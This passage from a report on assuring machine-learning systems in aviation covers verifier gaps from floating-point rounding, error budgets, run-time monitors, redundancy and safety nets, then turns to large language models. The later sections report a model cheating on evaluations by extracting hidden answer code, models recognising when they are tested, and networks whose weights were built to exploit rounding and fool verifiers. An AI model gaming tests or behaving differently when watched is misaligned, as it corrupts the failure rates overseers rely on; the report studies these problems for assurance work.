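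Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that such gaps exist under any fixed rounding mode if the device may add numbers in any order. Interval arithmetic is safe if the device always uses one known order and the verifier uses the same one. Otherwise the verifier needs the order that gives the most extreme result, and Szász and colleagues suspect finding it is NP-hard.

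To test existing verifiers, they took a network that reads handwritten digits and added neurons that calculate sums like these. The neurons detect the number format or the order of addition and, in the wrong environment, make the network misclassify almost everything. The researchers ran the three order-sensitive networks in eight environments, one for each combination of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. On a graphics processor, one network classified 0.11% of images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

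They then tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations in total, on five such networks. Every configuration missed the change of behaviour that depended on the number format. All ten detected the easiest order-dependent change, six missed a harder one, and all ten missed the hardest. None of the eight environments triggered the hardest change, but a sound verifier would still have to rule it out.

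This result shows that a sound verifier doesn't necessarily protect the deployed model. It doesn't show that ordinary networks often fail this way, because someone had to design the weights to cause the failure. A team that trains its own network is less exposed to this attack than one that buys a finished network.

### Verifying the code

A more direct solution is to verify the program that runs on the device, including its rounding. General software verifiers can in principle do this for C code. They can catch errors like one in SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by 1 + |x|. In exact arithmetic, its output always rises with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when x increases from 15 to 15.000003.

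*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such tools work. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 tasks, each a C program with a property and a known answer. The tasks range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 weights. Eight tools each had 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, they gave the right verdict on 11% of tasks, the wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest.

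Size was the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the single-layer tasks, at most 10% of the tasks in each group of purpose-built networks, and 3% of the tasks on control networks from VNN-COMP. Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms and ten were false proofs, all ten from one tool, PeSCo. CBMC solved the most tasks, 371, but was wrong on 121. ESBMC solved 162 and gave no wrong verdicts. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, but they ran the published version unchanged.

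Progress has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 tasks but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors. For now, the runway team could use these tools on the code for a single layer, but not on the whole camera network.

Manino and colleagues' benchmark also includes 208 VNN-COMP tasks with known counterexamples, which they translated into C. All but two still had a working counterexample. Rounding therefore rarely changed the answer in these networks, which nobody had designed to exploit rounding errors.

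### Adding rounding to the proof

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, instead calculates how far rounding can move the outputs and includes this in the proof. The method uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input changes. Suppose the winning score leads by 0.9, the constant is 2 and the image may change by 0.3. The lead can shrink by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so without rounding error the answer can't change. Murray's check also subtracts a bound on rounding error at the original image and another that covers all the permitted changes. If each bound is 0.05, a lead of at least 0.2 remains and the certificate stands, but if each is 0.2, they add up to more than the remaining 0.3 and the check fails.

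Murray first tested whether the original method was conservative enough to allow for rounding errors. In three ordinarily trained image networks, Murray found false certificates, but only for image changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in length. A search at the usual lengths, between 0.141 and 0.3, found none. Murray then added a million to every neuron in a late layer of the digit network and cancelled it in the next layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 certificates could then be shown to be false. The new check rejected all of the known false certificates.

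The cost of the stricter check varies widely:

| Images | Certified in real arithmetic | Certified with rounding | With an extra high-precision run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The last column uses a 64-bit run of the network to tighten the bound before deployment. The check takes milliseconds per image, so it convincingly answers Szász and colleagues for the networks it covers, which are fully connected and have simple activation functions such as ReLU. A runway detector would normally use other kinds of layer. The method certified nothing with 16-bit floating-point numbers. Murray's proofs are machine-checked, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

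### Exact copies and error budgets

If the deployed model outputs exactly the same bits as the trained one for every input, all the test results carry over. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, 2025) explains what the team has to specify to achieve this. Besides the formulas, the list includes the number formats and overflow behaviour, the order of every operation, the approximations for functions such as exponentials, and the way the processor stores and rounds intermediate results. Reproducing a training framework this exactly takes a lot of work, and the result applies to only one version of the framework.

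Their alternative is an error budget. They applied it to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The designer required an R² score, which measures how much of the variation a model explains, of at least 0.83, and the trained network reached 0.841. Valot and colleagues calculated that the deployed model would still meet all the designer's requirements if no prediction changed by more than 0.008. They then compared predictions on 4,288 samples:

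| Number format | Largest change | Within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on the embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit floating point with fewer significant digits (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

They ran the shorter formats only on a server, so those results still need confirming on the device. A model that exceeds the budget may still meet its requirement, but the team has to measure again.

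The runway team could use the same idea by tightening its test. Lowering the trained network's error limit on an 18-metre runway from nine metres to 8.5 leaves half a metre for error introduced by conversion. As long as conversion never moves the position by more than that, an approach that passed the stricter test also stays within the nine-metre limit on the device.

This reasoning fails where a tiny change can cause a large change in the output. If the network scores the runway at 0.503 and a taxiway at 0.500, changing each score by 0.002 can reverse the choice and move the reported position by 80 metres. The team therefore needs a budget for the scores too, and should count such near-ties as failures.

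Testing again on the target device is quicker than it sounds if the team has kept its recordings. Replaying 30,000 approaches of 100 seconds each takes about 35 days on one device, or three and a half days on ten. Retesting is probably the best option for the first deployment because it measures the failure rate directly. An error budget is more useful for later changes, because the team can compare two versions on any images, even without labels. It is close to a reference method because the procedure is explicit and the limit follows from the requirement. Its main weakness is that a comparison on sample images can't rule out a larger difference on others.

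### Restricted formats and qualified tools

Many of these problems start with an ambiguous model file. SONNX, the working group on a safety-related subset of ONNX, is trying to fix this. The French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry leads the group with Airbus, according to the institute's internship offer, *Proposition stage IRT* (2025). In January 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* called the group "still embryonic". It has since produced initial results, which Jenn presented in *SONNX* at a 2026 conference.

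Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, a participant's own account, describes a formally verified reference implementation. Developers could test their faster code against it, which would give different suppliers a common standard of correctness. This approach is less flexible, because a network may need operations outside the profile. Valot and colleagues had a similar problem even with ordinary ONNX. The open-source code generators they considered didn't support a layer in the weight estimator, so they rebuilt the model by hand in another tool.

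A precise format still doesn't guarantee that a converter follows it. DO-330, the aviation standard for tool qualification, has five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool's level depends on the software's assurance level and what a faulty tool could do. For the Level C runway system, a code generator whose output nobody checks would need TQL-3, because it could put an error into the aircraft. A program that only compares outputs would need TQL-5, because it could at worst miss an error.

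As with the training software, the team can qualify the small program that checks the converter's output instead of the converter itself. The team still has to review and test the generated code under DO-178C, because matching outputs on sample images don't rule out extra code.

### Which tests to repeat after a change

Suppose the processor's manufacturer discontinues it, or the team has to update the compiler. The following procedure combines the methods above:

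1. Check whether the weights have changed. If the team has retrained the network, even briefly, it should treat it as new and repeat all the tests and proofs.
2. If not, replay the same recordings on the old and new versions and note the largest difference in positions and scores. Include rare conditions and extreme inputs, such as an all-white image, which may cause an overflow that ordinary images don't.
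3. Measure running time and memory use again in every case. A network that gives the right position half a second late may be useless to the pilot.
4. If all the outputs are identical, keep the performance and robustness results. Keep a proof only if its assumptions about number formats, rounding and order of operations still hold.
5. If the outputs differ but stay within the budget, keep the results that left enough margin for the difference. Repeat the other tests, and any proof that doesn't allow for the new rounding.
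6. If any difference exceeds the budget, find the cause before testing again. Then repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the new device, and redo the proofs.

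## Limiting the harm of errors in operation

A network that passes the test of 30,000 approaches may still make a dangerous error in one approach in 10,000. The runway team therefore adds simpler parts that detect the network's errors or limit their effect. These parts sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong, and they help only if they work in the conditions in which the network fails.

### A simple fallback and a switch

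The simplex architecture pairs an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified backup. A monitor switches to the backup when the system is about to breach a safety limit, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains. Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance, and the standards organisation ASTM covers it in F3269, *Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

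Under F3269, the network can remain unassured, but the parts around it must meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment. These parts are an input manager that checks incoming data, the monitor, the switch and one or more recovery functions. ASTM wrote the standard with drones in mind, but it may also suit crewed aircraft. A human can act as the recovery function. In the runway system, for example, the switch blanks the display and the pilot continues by eye.

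The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. The 2017 edition, which ASTM reprints with its changes marked in *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), lists the delays the designer must add up. For example, a drone flying towards a boundary at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres if sensing, deciding and starting to brake take half a second. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 50 metres, so the monitor must trigger 60 metres before the boundary. It will also stop a drone that would have turned away by itself 55 metres from the boundary. The 2017 text advises designers to minimise such false alarms because they undermine users' confidence and disrupt operations.

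Some of the best backup controllers are hard to verify too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. The system keeps the last plan that passed the check and falls back on it if a new one fails. In one of the paper's case studies, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions, even though the networks occasionally give unsafe commands.

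These methods work best when the monitor can measure the danger directly. Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, compares the aircraft's state with the terrain and takes over if the pilot doesn't pull up. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) counts it as a successful run-time assurance system, but its complex function is a human, and it contains no neural network. The runway network is harder to protect because its output is the position itself, so the monitor needs another source for the position. The pilot might not need the camera if that source were good enough to check every output.

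Run-time assurance nevertheless has wide support. The 2023 paper describes it as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends it where complete verification is not feasible. A report for the FAA, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), assesses it along with other ways of reducing risk and concludes that certification needs new AI-specific standards and more research, particularly on real-time monitoring and on how people interact with AI.

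ASTM offers run-time assurance as a possible alternative to assurance during design, but EASA doesn't let developers lower a component's assurance level on the grounds that something else protects against its errors. ASTM's F3269 is close to a reference method for a drone that must stay inside a boundary, because the limit follows from the hazard. For a neural network that processes camera images, F3269 supplies the architecture but no working monitor.

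### Output limits and redundant channels

An output limit is the easiest protection to add. The aircraft moves only about 3.6 metres between two images, so the team could reject any reported position that jumps by more than a set distance, such as ten metres. This would catch a sudden switch to a taxiway 80 metres away, but not a network that has followed the taxiway from the start. Rejecting the value is safer than capping the change. A cap of ten metres per image would spread the jump smoothly over eight images, and the pilot would see a plausible path to the wrong strip. A false alarm does little harm if the system can briefly hold the previous position.

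Redundant channels calculate the same answer separately and compare results. Suppose three channels report that the aircraft is 2, 3 and 80 metres from the centreline. The median is 3, so the one bad channel does no harm. If two channels measure from the taxiway by mistake and the results are 3, 79 and 80, the median is 79, which is wrong.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. The system has cameras on the nose and both wings, each with its own network and input filter. The flight computer must announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The report, written for the FAA, isn't FAA policy, and it presents the redundancy as a simple illustration.

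The rule has two weaknesses. If darkness causes the same error in all three networks, their outputs agree and no alarm sounds. Ten cycles may also be too long. In the runway example, ten wrong images in a row already count as dangerous, so the alarm would not sound before the situation was dangerous. A shorter wait would catch errors sooner but would also cause more alarms over harmless disagreements.

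The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds. If the system blanks a display, the problem is minor for a pilot who can see the runway. For the steering system, Paul and colleagues class both lost and wrong position data as catastrophic, so a filter meant to prevent wrong data causes a catastrophic failure itself if it rejects good images.

### Recognising inputs the network can't handle

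Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they look for, and use runway detection as their example:

- An operating-domain monitor checks the stated conditions, such as visibility and descent angle.
- An out-of-distribution monitor looks for images unlike the training data, for instance by measuring how far the network's internal values are from those it produced in training.
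- An out-of-model-scope monitor tries to predict whether this particular network will be wrong, for instance because a detected runway suddenly disappears or changes size.

Out-of-distribution monitors have attracted a lot of research, but an unfamiliar image isn't necessarily one the network gets wrong. Dario and colleagues call unfamiliarity a rough proxy for error at best. Paul and colleagues' measurements, on simulated images from a public dataset, show why. The error here is the squared error in sideways position and heading, added together:

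| Training images | Test images | Condition seen in training? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | Afternoon | Yes | 3.3 |
| Afternoon | Overcast | No | 3.3 |
| Afternoon | Night | No | 68.9 |
| Night | Night | Yes | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | Night | Yes | 15.7 |

A monitor that rejected every unfamiliar condition would correctly reject night images for the afternoon network, but would needlessly reject overcast images. Training on a condition does not necessarily make a network safe in it. The monitor would also accept night images as familiar for the network trained on all conditions, although that network's error at night is more than four times its error in any other condition.

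High scores on public benchmarks would therefore be weak evidence of how well the runway monitor works. Researchers designed most of these detectors for classifying whole images, and Dario and colleagues found very few for the harder task of locating objects. The network's own confidence is also unreliable, because networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers. According to Paul and colleagues, how to define an abnormal image and how to detect a network's failures at runtime are still open questions.

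The team should instead score each monitor on how well it detects the runway network's actual errors and how many false alarms it raises per approach. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of images flags about ten of the 1,000 images in every approach. Waiting for several flagged images in a row removes isolated false alarms, but not those that come in runs. If the tuned monitor needlessly blanks the display in 1% of approaches, it would do so about 1,000 times in 100,000 approaches, and would blank it nine times for a real error. Pilots who see more than a hundred false alarms for each real one may well stop using the system.

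### When the network and the monitor fail together

The rate of dangerous errors that reach the pilot is

P(network error) × P(monitor misses it, given a network error).

For the runway system, multiplying 10⁻⁴ by the monitor's miss rate of 1/10 gives 10⁻⁵, which just meets the target. But the team may have measured that miss rate on errors unlike those that occur in service.

Suppose half the network's dangerous errors happen in patches of fog that the airport's visibility report missed. Fog also hides the details that the monitor relies on, so the monitor misses 90% of those errors and 10% of the rest. Overall it misses half, and the rate of undetected errors becomes 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the target. A test that included only errors in clear air would still show a miss rate of 10%. To meet the target with this monitor, the limit on the network's own error rate would have to fall to 2 × 10⁻⁵.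 Showing that the network meets this limit would take about 150,000 approaches without an error.

Parts built by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson compared 27 separately written versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder for everyone to handle.

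The team can measure the dependence between two channels by counting joint failures, where both channels fail on the same approach. If each channel fails in 100 of 10,000 difficult approaches and the failures are independent, the expected number of joint failures is one. If the team finds 40, the channels fail together 40 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The team should also count joint failures separately for each condition, because 40 in haze may need a different remedy than 40 at one airport.

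To test a monitor, the team needs a collection of real network errors. If the monitor catches all of 29 independent errors, the team can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten. If one miss is allowed, the same claim requires 46 errors. At an error rate of 10⁻⁴, collecting 29 errors takes about 290,000 ordinary approaches. Searches in simulation can find errors much faster, but the team then has to weight each error by how often its conditions occur. Otherwise, if a search found 25 errors in glare and four in fog, the result would mostly reflect how well the monitor catches errors in glare.

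Alternatively, the team can test the network and monitor as one system against the limit of 10⁻⁵. This needs about 300,000 approaches without an undetected dangerous error, but it requires no assumption about dependence. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as radar, reduces the dependence more than adding a second network that uses the same camera, because fog in the camera image affects both networks.

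### Safety nets

If a function has few enough possible inputs, the developer can find all the network's errors before release and correct them in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source relatives of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. Each starts from a table that gives the right advisory for every point on a grid of encounters. The method has three steps:

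1. Train networks on the whole table. Nothing needs to be held back for testing, because the aim is to memorise the table.
2. Run the networks on every grid point and compare each answer with the table.
3. Store every point where they disagree in a smaller table, the safety net. In flight, the system looks there first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

| | HCAS (turn left or right) | VCAS (climb or descend) |
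|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points checked | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Networks correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions stored (calculated) | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Size of networks and safety net | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories, one byte per point (calculated) | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, however poor the network is. A worse network only makes the safety net larger. This exact result replaces the statistical bound in EASA's objective LM-04 and is a much stronger argument than any of the bounds for large networks. Christensen and colleagues have released their code, so other teams can repeat the check.

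The saving in memory is less convincing. They compare their sizes with the 4 GiB needed for a much larger ACAS X table, but a plain list of advisories for these grids would take less space than the safety nets, as the last row shows. A more compact format could shrink the VCAS version to an estimated 20 MiB, though both systems are so small that they hardly need a network.

Full ACAS Xu would need a safety net, but storing it would be difficult. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the system with its own network has about 1.2 billion states. With 40 parts and the same share of errors as HCAS, the safety net would hold about 170 million exceptions. At 13 bytes per exception, their figure for the compact HCAS format, it would take up 2.2 GB. They cite 512 MB of memory for a current flight computer.

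The guarantee also covers only the grid points. Real encounters fall between them, and the system rounds each one to the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate. If the 41 bearings in HCAS are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, so the bearing can be wrong by up to 4.5°, or almost 800 feet sideways at a range of 10,000 feet. In 2021, Damour and colleagues avoided this gap by building a safety net from proofs of agreement over whole boxes, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

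A safety net cannot be built for the runway camera, because there are too many possible images to check and nobody has a table of the right answers to check them against. Paul and colleagues' network uses images of only 8 × 16 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible images, and checking a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

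### Watching the system in service

The runway system's operating conditions can change after release as airports repaint markings, lenses age and operators fly to new places. Suppose 50 aircraft fly a total of 1,000 approaches a day, 20 each. If wet runways made up 5% of the test, the operator would expect about 50 wet-runway approaches a day. A rise to 200 would show almost at once, but it may only be due to a rainy day, so the operator should compare whole seasons.

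A rising failure rate takes much longer to notice. In 100 days, a network at its limit makes about ten dangerous errors, including those that the monitor catches. If the rate has doubled, it makes about 20. An operator who investigates after 16 or more errors in that period would have an 84% chance of noticing the doubling and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The operator can find these errors after landing by comparing the recorded output with the aircraft's surveyed and satellite positions, much as the team labelled its training images.

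Each incident record should include the images, the network's outputs, the monitor's readings, the weather, the pilot's account and the exact version of the weights. The operator should also keep a random sample of uneventful approaches. If the operator saves only approaches with an alarm, it loses the errors that the monitor missed.

The team should decide before release how it will respond to each signal:

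| Signal | First response | Reason to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| More wet runways than in the test | Recalculate the failure rate with the new shares | The new rate exceeds the limit |
| More alarms on one aircraft | Clean and recalibrate the camera | None, if the alarms stop |
| More alarms at one airport | Suspend use there and look for changes such as new markings | The change is permanent or likely elsewhere |
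| A dangerous error that the monitor missed | Suspend use in those conditions and replay similar recordings | The replays show that the error recurs |

Restricting the operating domain is usually faster and safer than retraining, which produces a new network that has no test record and needs approval. Retraining can also change how well the monitor works. ASTM lists easier upgrades of the complex function as a benefit of run-time assurance, and this holds if the monitor measures the danger directly, as Auto GCAS does. But the runway team measured its monitor's miss rate of one in ten on the old network's errors. The new network may make fewer errors, but they may be of kinds that the monitor is worse at catching, so the team has to measure the miss rate again.

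## Applying these methods to general-purpose models

Suppose the runway team also wants software that reads the notices airports publish and shows the pilot whether the runway is open. A large language model could do this. Developers train this kind of network on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The same model can also write programs or answer medical questions, so it is called general-purpose. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act, for example by running commands or sending messages. Several steps of the process that worked for the camera network fail for general-purpose models.

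### Which steps stop working

The operating domain is the first problem. The team could describe the camera's domain with ranges of distance and visibility, but text has no comparable parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token notices. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with access only to inputs and outputs would, in the worst case, have to try them all. Verification becomes practical if the domain has a simple structure. If every notice read "runway X closed until Y", with 36 runway numbers and 1,440 times of day, the team could test all 51,840 of them, but an ordinary program could then process the notices too.

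*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that a complete specification would probably also make the network unnecessary. A request such as "summarise what matters for this flight" has many acceptable answers, unlike "Is the runway open?", which has a right one. For an agent, the requirements must also cover whatever it might do while pursuing its goal. Each action changes the inputs the agent receives next, so its domain depends partly on its own behaviour.

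Nobody can review the training data either. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read ten trillion words. The team therefore can't check that the data is complete or that it doesn't contain the team's test notices.

If the team rents access to a model over the internet, it may not know which weights it has tested. *Sable* (2026) explains that a customer can't tell which model wrote a reply, or whether the provider has quantised the weights more than advertised. An unannounced change of weights would invalidate the team's test results. The AI company Anthropic and several partners have built a prototype, FlashProve, that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, though not that the reply is correct. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype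 for MoE models* (2026), it works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, and checking a proof takes about 17 seconds. Generating a reply with a proof takes about 72 times as much processor time as generating the reply alone.

Counting failures still works if the use is narrow enough. If the team freezes the weights and the instructions, and tests the system on 30,000 notices drawn at random from those it will read, finding zero dangerous errors supports the same 10⁻⁴ limit as for the camera, but only for this task.

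### Proofs for transformers

Language models are transformers, networks built around a calculation called attention. For each token, an attention head scores the other tokens for relevance. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the head combines information from the tokens in those proportions. Unlike a ReLU, softmax needs exponentials and division. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) notes that exact solvers based on linear arithmetic can't represent these operations, so verifiers have to use bounds that are sound but incomplete. The paper also attacks the model to see how loose the bounds are. The true limit lies between the largest change that the verifier can certify and the smallest harmful change that an attack finds.

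The bounds become tighter if the verifier uses the fact that the attention shares add up to one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens whose shares lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two shares to both be 0.5. But the three lower limits add up to one, so the shares must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token always gets the most attention.

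Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in versions with 124 million and 355 million weights. One property they tried to prove was that an attention head keeps giving most attention to the same token when the numbers representing the text change slightly. Earlier researchers had identified two heads that detect a repeated name. In tests on 60 sentences with the smallest change, they could prove the property for one head in every sentence and for the other in only one sentence. When they made the change four times as large, the proof failed for both heads.

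This is useful for studying how models work, because inspecting single sentences had put both heads in the same category. It is much less useful for safety, because the property concerns only one step inside the model. The proof also covers only changes of about 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so it doesn't apply to any other sentence, even one that differs by a single word.

Zhang and colleagues also report results for the complete 124-million-weight model, which they believe nobody had done before. These results rely on a sampled estimate of one error term, doubled as a safety margin, so they aren't strict proofs. A search of 450 cases, a third of them on GPT-2, found no counterexample. For the larger version, the method certified 41.1% of cases as robust, and an attack showed that at most 90.9% were. Each sample took about 45 minutes, and Llama 4 Maverick has over 1,100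 times as many weights.

More hardware would help only to some extent. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) divided a network's weights between two graphics processors. This reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide, fully connected networks and left the bounds identical to the last bit. But when the verifier also used branch and bound, most of the memory went to settings it stores for each neuron, so dividing the weights didn't remove the main bottleneck.

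Another option is to train a model whose output can change only slowly with its input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues against this because it would force attention to spread over many tokens, when some tasks require picking out exactly one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to guarantee a limit on the probability of rare unsafe behaviour, and criticises existing estimates because their accuracy is not guaranteed. Such a limit is closer to what the runway team needs, since the team's requirement is also a probability. The team would still have to know which notices occur in service and how often.

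### Measuring general-purpose models

Because proofs cover so little, developers rely on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Four recent cases show how much a score can depend on factors other than the model's ability.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model gets a description of a bug and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). For example, some tests required a function name that wasn't in the description, and others checked for features that the description didn't include.

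The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. It represents 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If they were all impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen details of the solutions in training. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Unlike the runway team, the developer can't fix this leakage by splitting the data again. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it too.

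The scoring rule can matter even more than the tasks. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

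| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure makes most sense for a user who wants the task done properly, but it can underestimate what the model could do without cheating. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. Even with a fixed rule, the result depends on whether the evaluator detects the cheating.

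ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. A harness, the software that connects the model to the game, determines what the model can carry over from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations, the best score was 99.9%. These two scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the setting is the same:

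| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Both scores can be right, but comparing them is misleading because they measure different combinations of model and software. Aviation's draft standard avoids this confusion by treating a model and its data processing as one constituent. A safety team should likewise test the model with the harness it will use in service.

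Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings would correctly identify the test in a pair containing one of each 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models may be better at this. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not report a rate.

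This matters because every estimate of a failure rate depends on the model behaving the same way in tests and in service. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one of every 1,000 real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 90% of tests. In 30,000 test tasks, the team would see about three failures instead of 30 and underestimate the rate by a factor of ten. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was so obvious. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

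### What developers use instead

Developers of the most capable models have turned to capability thresholds. A threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as automating AI research, and the developer commits to stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. An older edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it covered called for evaluations designed to bring out a model's full abilities, typically during training and both before and after deployment. The policies also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards were insufficient. These thresholds address how much harm a model could do. They don't limit how often it errs, as the runway limit does, so a model could misread one notice in ten and still stay below every threshold.

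Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold can also depend on judgement. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. Because METR's own measurement had failed, it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but another evaluator couldn't derive it from a written pass criterion.

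Outside evaluators make such judgements more credible, though they lack the powers of an aviation authority. OpenAI gave METR access to a version of Sol without safeguards and to its raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works towards an answer. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR did not change its conclusions, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

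A safety case would combine this evidence into a single argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and its definition of development includes training. A case for a training run is harder to make than one for a finished network because the weights don't exist yet. The developer has to argue from earlier models, forecasts of the new model's capabilities, and controls on the training environment. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan still describe the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent".

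### Could these become reference methods?

Supporters can point out that adversarial testing was just as disorderly until AutoAttack gave researchers a common test. Several of the problems above also have practical remedies. Anyone can check whether a benchmark's tests reject a correct program, and ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, clearly labeled. Cryptographic proofs could show exactly which weights produced a score. Laws may also add pressure for common methods. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how its safety practices align with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

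A serious obstacle is that benchmarks can become outdated much faster than standards are written. SWE-bench Pro went from hard to mostly solved in eight months, while the aviation working group has spent more than six years on its draft standard. Any benchmark named in a standard would probably be obsolete by the time the standard was published. Specifying how to build and check new tests seems more promising, but laboratories would then have to show that different tests built this way give comparable results.

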